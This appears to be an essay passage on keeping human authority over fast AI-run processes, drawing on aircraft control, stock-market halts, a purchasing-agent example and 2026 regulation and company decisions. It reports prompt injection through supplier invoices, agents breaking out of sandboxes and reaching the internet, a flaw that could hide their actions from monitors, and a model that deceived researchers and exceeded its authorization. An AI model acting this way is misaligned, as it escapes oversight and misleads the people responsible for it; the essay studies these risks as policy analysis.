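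In one example, a drone searching for a cyclist on a red bicycle found a damaged blue one. When asked twice whether the blue bicycle mattered, the language model answered yes once and no once. A person could settle the question in a few seconds from a photograph, which makes their answer a good command to ask for, unlike approval of 30,000 lines of code.

### Slowing a market to human time

Stock markets are a well-documented case of people capping the speed of an automated process. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order hit an already falling market. The main stock-index futures contract fell by more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes, according to a report that September by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. The futures exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied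 and began to recover.

Most individual stocks had no such pause. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash. It probably helped by interrupting the programs that were reacting to each other and giving buyers a moment to return. Even a brief stop may therefore break a feedback loop before people understand it.

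Regulators then extended pauses to individual stocks. Under the rules that began to take effect in 2013, a large company's shares can't normally trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The band is a rate limit, because the price can follow a real change in value as the average catches up, but it can't suddenly jump past the band. Regulators also tightened an older rule for the whole market, which now halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index and again at 13 percent, and closes the market for the day at 20 percent.

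The evidence on whether halts work is mixed. The whole US stock market halted four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But its members had helped run the halt system, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts.

The single-stock pauses did worse on 24 August 2015, when SEC staff counted 1,278 of them in 471 stocks and funds. Trading in many funds paused while the shares they owned kept trading, or the reverse, so traders could no longer use one price to correct the other. Pausing one part of a connected process can cut off the corrections that other parts rely on.

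In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a theoretical model to show how a halt can bring on the fall it is meant to stop, because investors who expect to be locked in sell early. China's thresholds were also so close together that, after the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market.

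For AI-run processes, the equivalent of a price band would be a cap on how many changes agents can put into use per hour, with an automatic stop when they reach it. The market record supports applying caps across connected systems and leaving a wide gap between the first stop and the last. It also supports monitoring activity just below the limit, since agents that can detect a limit may change their behaviour before they reach it.

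### Reserve and a safe way to fail

An unstable aircraft with no spare elevator travel is lost after the next large gust. Reviewers have a similar limit in their free time. In the simplest model of a queue, where work reaches one reviewer at random and each item takes an average of s hours, the average time from arrival to completion is

T = s / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up. If a review takes half an hour, and an error doubles every two hours as before, the delays look like this.

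| Reviewer's time already in use | Average time until the review is done | Growth of the error in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 10 hours | 32 times |

If faults don't spread, a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time is almost twice as productive as one who is busy 50 percent of the time. If faults do spread, the second reviewer's idle time is worth far more than the lost output. He and colleagues measured a doubling of reviewers' load, which would triple the delay for a reviewer who went from 40 percent busy to 80 percent. Their reviewers seem to have avoided some of that delay by approving more changes without comment.

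The test aircraft in Hobbs and colleagues' plan keep another kind of reserve by holding experimental controllers to limits narrower than the aircraft's own, so a human safety pilot who takes over still has room to recover. If a controller exceeds those limits, the system switches it off and the aircraft again handles like an ordinary F-16 or Learjet, which the pilot already knows how to fly. A company could similarly let agents change only part of its systems at a time and keep the last good version ready to restore.

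Much software can be paused, unlike an X-29 in flight. A paused research agent does no further harm and loses none of its work. Pausing is less useful for a payment system or a power grid, because people depend on it every minute and a stop is itself a failure.

Stopping also helps little if nobody understands what has stopped. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An engineer who has never read the agents' code would be in much the same position as the crew of Air France 447, who had to take over an aircraft whose state they had not been following.

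Bodkin and colleagues propose to test for this directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it, without AI help, in a meeting like a thesis defence. If they could not, any release that depended on the work would wait until they could. The auditors would need to check only a sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

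The audits are still a proposal. They would be far too slow to catch a fault that spreads in hours, and a team might explain its design well and still miss a flaw in it. But they could establish whether anyone is able to take over, which figures on blocked actions or reversed changes don't measure.

### Slowing down, checking with AI, or steering less

Meeting all six requirements would be expensive, and people disagree about which of them to relax. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay of 12 September 2026 that the industry should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. According to the same report, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks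 about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

In the doubling example, slowing the process works as well as speeding up review, but Amodei's proposal would slow model improvement instead. A company that stopped improving its models would still have agents that write code faster than its staff can read it. The slowdown would give people time to build and test better checks before a more capable model made the old ones unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues mention another pacing proposal that would act more directly on the loop by requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its own AI research.

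It is unclear how much the industry would slow down. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *אנתרופיק מציגה* that Amodei wanted to moderate the pace without giving up commercial advantage or the US lead. If nobody has to give up a lead, the slowdown may be small. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia replied that companies would pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

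Using AI to check AI is closest to what aircraft designers did when they used a faster controller to manage a fast process. Companies are already doing this, and the flat reversal rate in He and colleagues' study is modest evidence in its favour. The risk is that the checkers share blind spots, which is the worry engineers had about four identical flight computers. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, 1 percent of faults get past both. But if 5 percent of faults fall in a blind spot the checkers share, at least 5 percent get past both, and a third checker of the same kind won't catch those.

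Researchers have worked for years on scalable oversight, methods that let people with limited time or ability supervise more capable AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues report progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. The monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI are in use, but they check for forbidden or suspicious behaviour and would not flag an agent that follows every rule but gets the science wrong.

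The remaining choice is to accept less human steering in exchange for speed, which is often sensible. People lose little by not reviewing a change that can't spread and that anyone can undo, and they give up a lot of speed by insisting on review. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI cuts the rest to nothing, the project goes only five times faster, a limit that doesn't apply to a competitor that skips review.

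Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such sensible choices could together weaken people's influence over their institutions. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI does more of this, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever disobeys an instruction. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' consent. Voting, spending or striking might then have little effect, and a weakened public would have trouble reversing the change.

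In flight terms, the pilot's control authority would shrink a little each year while the aircraft kept flying well. The paper relies on argument and historical parallels rather than measurements, and its conclusion is not inevitable. People could keep ownership and legal rights in an economy that no longer needed their labour, as pensioners do now, and AI advisers might help them use those rights better. But pensioners live among working voters who expect to retire, and so have a reason to protect pensioners' rights. The argument does show why it isn't enough to check, one process at a time, whether less steering would be harmless.

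### Where the comparison fails

The X-29's engineers could check their model of the aircraft by comparing its predicted stability margins with measurements in flight. Nobody has a validated model of how errors grow in a company full of AI agents, let alone in an economy. Even the overall speed is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's staff had about 11 weeks of internal data and still disagreed on some points. Without such a model, it is useful to ask about the doubling time in the worked example, but nobody can design to a specific value.

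The growth may not even be exponential. A fault might do no harm for months, then cause problems everywhere at once when a company switches on a feature that depends on the faulty component. A faster review cycle would give no warning of this.

The inner loop in an aircraft is also a fixed rule that engineers can read. If the inner loop is an AI, its errors are harder to predict, and the system it controls can respond to it. OpenAI's model found gaps in its safeguards, whereas an airframe diverges because of how air flows over it and doesn't search for gaps in the control law. Control theory has methods for handling opponents as well as gusts, but the X-29's engineers relied on margins that covered only gusts. A monitor that caught every known trick last month may therefore be less safe than its record suggests.

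The aircraft comparison is weakest for society as a whole. A pilot who wants the nose five degrees above the horizon can read the error off an instrument. Some consequences of AI can't be measured that quickly, however fast the technology moves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's own observation that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed, or hold an election before its constitutional date. If elections are four years apart, a problem that doubles each year would grow sixteenfold between votes.

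Voters also disagree about the goal. A flight controller takes its target from the pilot, and no control law can supply one when voters want different things. Some would count the loss of a profession to AI as an error to correct, and others as the purpose of the whole process. They may change their minds as they live with the results, partly under the influence of the AI systems they are trying to steer.

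## Who should have final authority over an AI-run process?

The limits in an AI-run process mainly restrain the machine, unlike an airliner's envelope protection, which restrains the pilot. People cap how much the AI system may spend and restrict which files it may change and whom it may contact. Pilots objected to hard limits mainly because they took control away from a skilled professional in an emergency. Hard limits on an AI usually don't do that, so they are easier to accept. The same dispute arises only when the people in charge want the AI to go further than a limit allows.

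"Overriding" an AI-run process can also mean either lifting a limit on the system or cancelling one of its decisions. Lifting a limit gives the system more power, while cancelling a decision usually gives it less. A company can therefore let any employee stop an order but require two senior people to approve a higher spending cap. Aircraft designers can't separate the two kinds of override so neatly, because an aircraft has to keep flying.

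### Who holds which power in a purchasing system

Mayer Brown, a law firm, reports in *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) that companies are rapidly giving purchasing work to AI agents, often with little or no human intervention. OpenAI's example of work for its Terra model is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

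Suppose a company that makes pumps lets an AI agent compare suppliers, negotiate, place orders and pay. On an Airbus or a Boeing, the pilot and the designers divide the four powers. At the pump company, five parties might share them.

| Party | Main power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User (a plant manager) | Choosing the goal | Asks for 400 bearings by 1 March |
| Operator (the company) | Setting most of the limits | Caps each order at $20,000 |
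| Auditor | Overriding a limit, together with the finance director | Countersigns orders above the cap |
| Developer of the AI model | Switching off | Can withdraw the model from every customer |
| State | Setting limits that nobody in the company can lift | Bans purchases from sanctioned suppliers |

The company can also switch off its own agent, and the developer limits it by training the model to refuse some requests. An auditor who approves orders can't judge them independently later, so a real company might have a second manager countersign them instead.

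If a machine breaks on a Saturday and the replacement part costs $60,000, the plant manager knows why the company needs the part but can't lift the spending cap that blocks the purchase. The auditor can help lift the cap but has never seen the machine. If the auditor can't be reached until Monday, the cap is a hard limit all weekend, whatever the company's policy says.

The $20,000 cap on each order may also fail to limit total spending. An agent that places 50 orders a day could commit $1 million within the cap, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

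Suppliers could take some of this authority without anyone granting it, by hiding instructions in the invoices that a purchasing agent reads. Hidden instructions of this kind, in any text an AI system reads, are called prompt injection. OpenAI says that in its own tests, Terra resisted such attacks well. But *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security managers, advises companies to require human approval for costly or irreversible actions, or to tighten the other safeguards, when an agent reads untrusted text.

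The guide separates authority, which is what an AI may do, from autonomy, which is how independently it may act. It also treats spending as a separate class of action. The pump company could let its agent read catalogues freely, request quotes within set limits, and pay only after approval. Permission to act without approval would expire unless a named person renewed it, so nobody could leave a risky setting in place through neglect.

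Someone also has to decide which cases reach a person. In the search-drone system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe, one language-model step lists safety and legal concerns about a plan, and another turns them into decisions for the human operator. If the second step produces no decisions, the system skips that human check. So if the model misses a concern, the operator gets neither the warning nor the chance to decide. A fixed threshold, such as a dollar amount, is cruder but doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

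### Matching authority to ability

In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) studied how to divide control between drivers and automated cars. They argue that ability, authority and responsibility should match. People shouldn't have authority they can't use, or responsibility for something they had no authority to change. An auditor who has to countersign 300 orders in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. That may be enough time to check a price, but not to find out whether the supplier exists.

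Ability also changes during operation, for example when a driver falls asleep, so authority may have to move from one party to another. Flemisch and colleagues consider these transfers a critical difficulty. The crew of Air France 447 faced an abrupt transfer.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a person pressing a button. Two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gave it a precise sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

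- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

These conditions don't require a person to approve every action. If the pump company's agent ignores evidence of forced labour at a cheap supplier, it fails the tracking condition even if the auditor signs every order. An agent that drops the supplier automatically could meet both conditions, provided somebody at the company understands how it makes that choice and takes responsibility for it.

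The theory is more useful for identifying empty approvals than for determining who should decide. The plant manager wants bearings quickly, the finance director wants them cheaply, and the public may care most about how the supplier treats its workers. When these reasons conflict, an agent can't follow them all, and tracking doesn't rank them. The theory also doesn't specify how much the responsible person has to understand.

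### Limits that no operator can lift

The pump company's bank could refuse every payment to a sanctioned supplier and let nobody override the refusal. This would stop dishonest people as well as a faulty AI, since a bribed manager or a thief with a stolen password couldn't get around it either. It would also protect honest staff, because there is no point in threatening a clerk who can't release the money. These are strong arguments for a fixed limit when the harm can't be undone.

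Rogers's objection to hard limits on aircraft still applies, because the designer has to anticipate every case. If an AI cannot buy from sanctioned firms, and one of them has the same name as the only maker of a vital seal, production may stop until someone outside the company corrects the mistake. A hard limit therefore gives final authority to whoever can change it. For limits built into an AI model, that is the developer, which can tighten or loosen them for all its customers in one update. Customers need at least a quick way to appeal.

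The limit also has to hold against an AI that may find a way around it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes tests in which OpenAI told teams of agents to break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments they work in. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to get out undetected by its monitors.

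However, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pump company should therefore have its bank enforce the most important spending limits, since the agent might exceed a cap set in its own instructions.

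### Limits an operator can lift, with a warning and a record

With a soft limit, the plant manager sees a warning, gives a reason and gets the $60,000 part on Saturday, and the system records who approved it. A soft limit can therefore cope with cases the designers didn't foresee. The record also helps them improve the limit. If staff override the limit thirty times a month and every order proves sound, it is probably too low.

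But someone who can lift a limit can also do so for a bad reason. Fraudsters already pose as chief executives to hurry staff into making payments, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

A soft cap is still worth having if the wrong approvals it allows cost less than the delays it prevents. Suppose the cap stops 1,000 orders a year, of which 990 are sound and ten are fraudulent. Delaying a sound order costs $500, so a hard cap costs $495,000 a year. Under a soft cap, staff release all the sound orders but also some of the fraudulent ones.

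| Loss from one fraudulent order | Share of fraudulent orders staff can release before the hard cap becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| $60,000 | 82% |
| $600,000 | 8% |
| $6 million | 0.8% |

At $60,000 an order, the soft cap is cheaper even if the staff are careless. At $6 million, it is cheaper only if they catch more than 99 percent of the frauds, which is a lot to expect of busy people. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of staff time, but they show why one rule for every limit would be a mistake.

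A company can also make the override harder to misuse. It can require a second approver who hasn't seen the first one's decision, or a delay long enough to phone the supplier. It can limit each approval to a single order and store the record where approvers can't edit it. The guide for security managers also recommends rechecking a sample of approvals, because approvers tend to trust the AI's proposals too readily.

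These precautions matter more when the override controls an AI system that could help its owner gain power over other people. An official or executive who could lift such a system's limits without anyone else's approval might be more dangerous than the system with its limits in place. For such a system, the second approver should be someone the first can't fire.

### Automatic intervention when human time runs out

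Suppose a faulty sales forecast makes the agent order more and more parts, so that the money it has committed doubles every hour. The company can afford to commit at most $800,000, and its staff need two hours to notice, understand and stop the orders, so they need an alarm when the total reaches $200,000. If the total doubles every 15 minutes instead, it doubles eight times in those two hours, and the alarm has to sound at about $3,100, which the company could spend in an ordinary morning's purchasing.

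Critics are right that a human override is useless against such fast failures, because staff have the authority to stop the agent but no realistic chance of doing so in time. They can still use that authority in advance by deciding when an automatic stop should act and what it should do. The F-16's ground-collision system works this way, and its pilots helped choose the timing. At the pump company, software could freeze new orders when commitments reach $800,000, and staff could lift the freeze once they understood the cause.

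A freeze on orders is reasonably safe for a pump maker, which can usually survive late parts, but it could leave a hospital without medicines. Seasonal buying may also look like a runaway agent's orders. And anyone who learns what triggers the freeze could cause one on purpose, for example by placing fake orders that inflate the forecast. Automatic intervention therefore works best where the fault grows quickly and the stop does little harm and is easy to reverse.

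A sensible pump company would use all three arrangements. Its bank would enforce the sanctions list and a monthly spending limit, two managers acting together could lift the order cap, and software would freeze new orders when spending rose faster than staff could review it. The company should have final authority over ordinary purchases, because it knows what it needs and bears most of the losses. The case for giving final authority to the developer or the state is strongest where a mistake would harm people outside the company.

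### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to an accident often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the Air France 447 crash, after which much of the public criticism fell on the pilots.

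A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to predict her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

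Vasquez did have some control. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. But Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one and left that person to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people do this kind of monitoring badly.

US regulators are now stating who is responsible for an AI system's conduct. In November 2026, enforcement staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued guidance on the use of AI in energy trading. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), relying on AI is no defence against a charge of market manipulation. FERC will hold the company, and possibly individual traders, responsible even if the AI directed the trades.

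The guidance stops companies from blaming the software, but they could still blame a trader who had no practical way to follow it. FERC's recommended precautions are better because they are jobs for the whole company, such as regular audits and back-testing (running a trading strategy on past data to see how it would have behaved). In the purchasing case, the auditor had 96 seconds per order and the fraud took an hour to uncover, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

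### Who holds authority under current rules

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and operators. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, much as Flemisch and colleagues recommend. The Act gives no general figure for how quickly overseers must be able to act.

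These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary purchasing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the pump company even then.

The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are also expected to make sure their models don't break into other systems.

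Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or standard testing method. An outsider will therefore learn more about the models, but the companies will keep the power to set limits and switch systems off.

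The accord may still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Prosecutors have also begun to look at how companies divide authority. On 3 December, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, and one of its officials urged those companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

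The federal government has mainly asked to examine models before their release. An executive order in June sought a month's access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Congress could go further. Democrats won both houses in November, and many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form any action will take.

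### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

For now, a developer's own decisions are the main check on its most capable models. OpenAI slowed down at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked.

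In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

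These decisions are evidence that a company can restrain itself even when that puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave up a major release while competing with Anthropic for business customers. But both training pauses followed escapes, so they are better evidence that OpenAI will react to trouble than that it can prevent it.

OpenAI also held all four powers throughout. It chose what to build, wrote the limits, decided when it had met them, and stopped and restarted the training. Its safety rules call for development to halt when a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate. In October it released Terra, which meets the Critical threshold, to all its Plus subscribers with the protections it had built for an earlier model.

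OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified the fixes. The auditor that OpenAI has promised to hire could verify them, but the accord's published terms do not give the auditor the power to keep a training run switched off.
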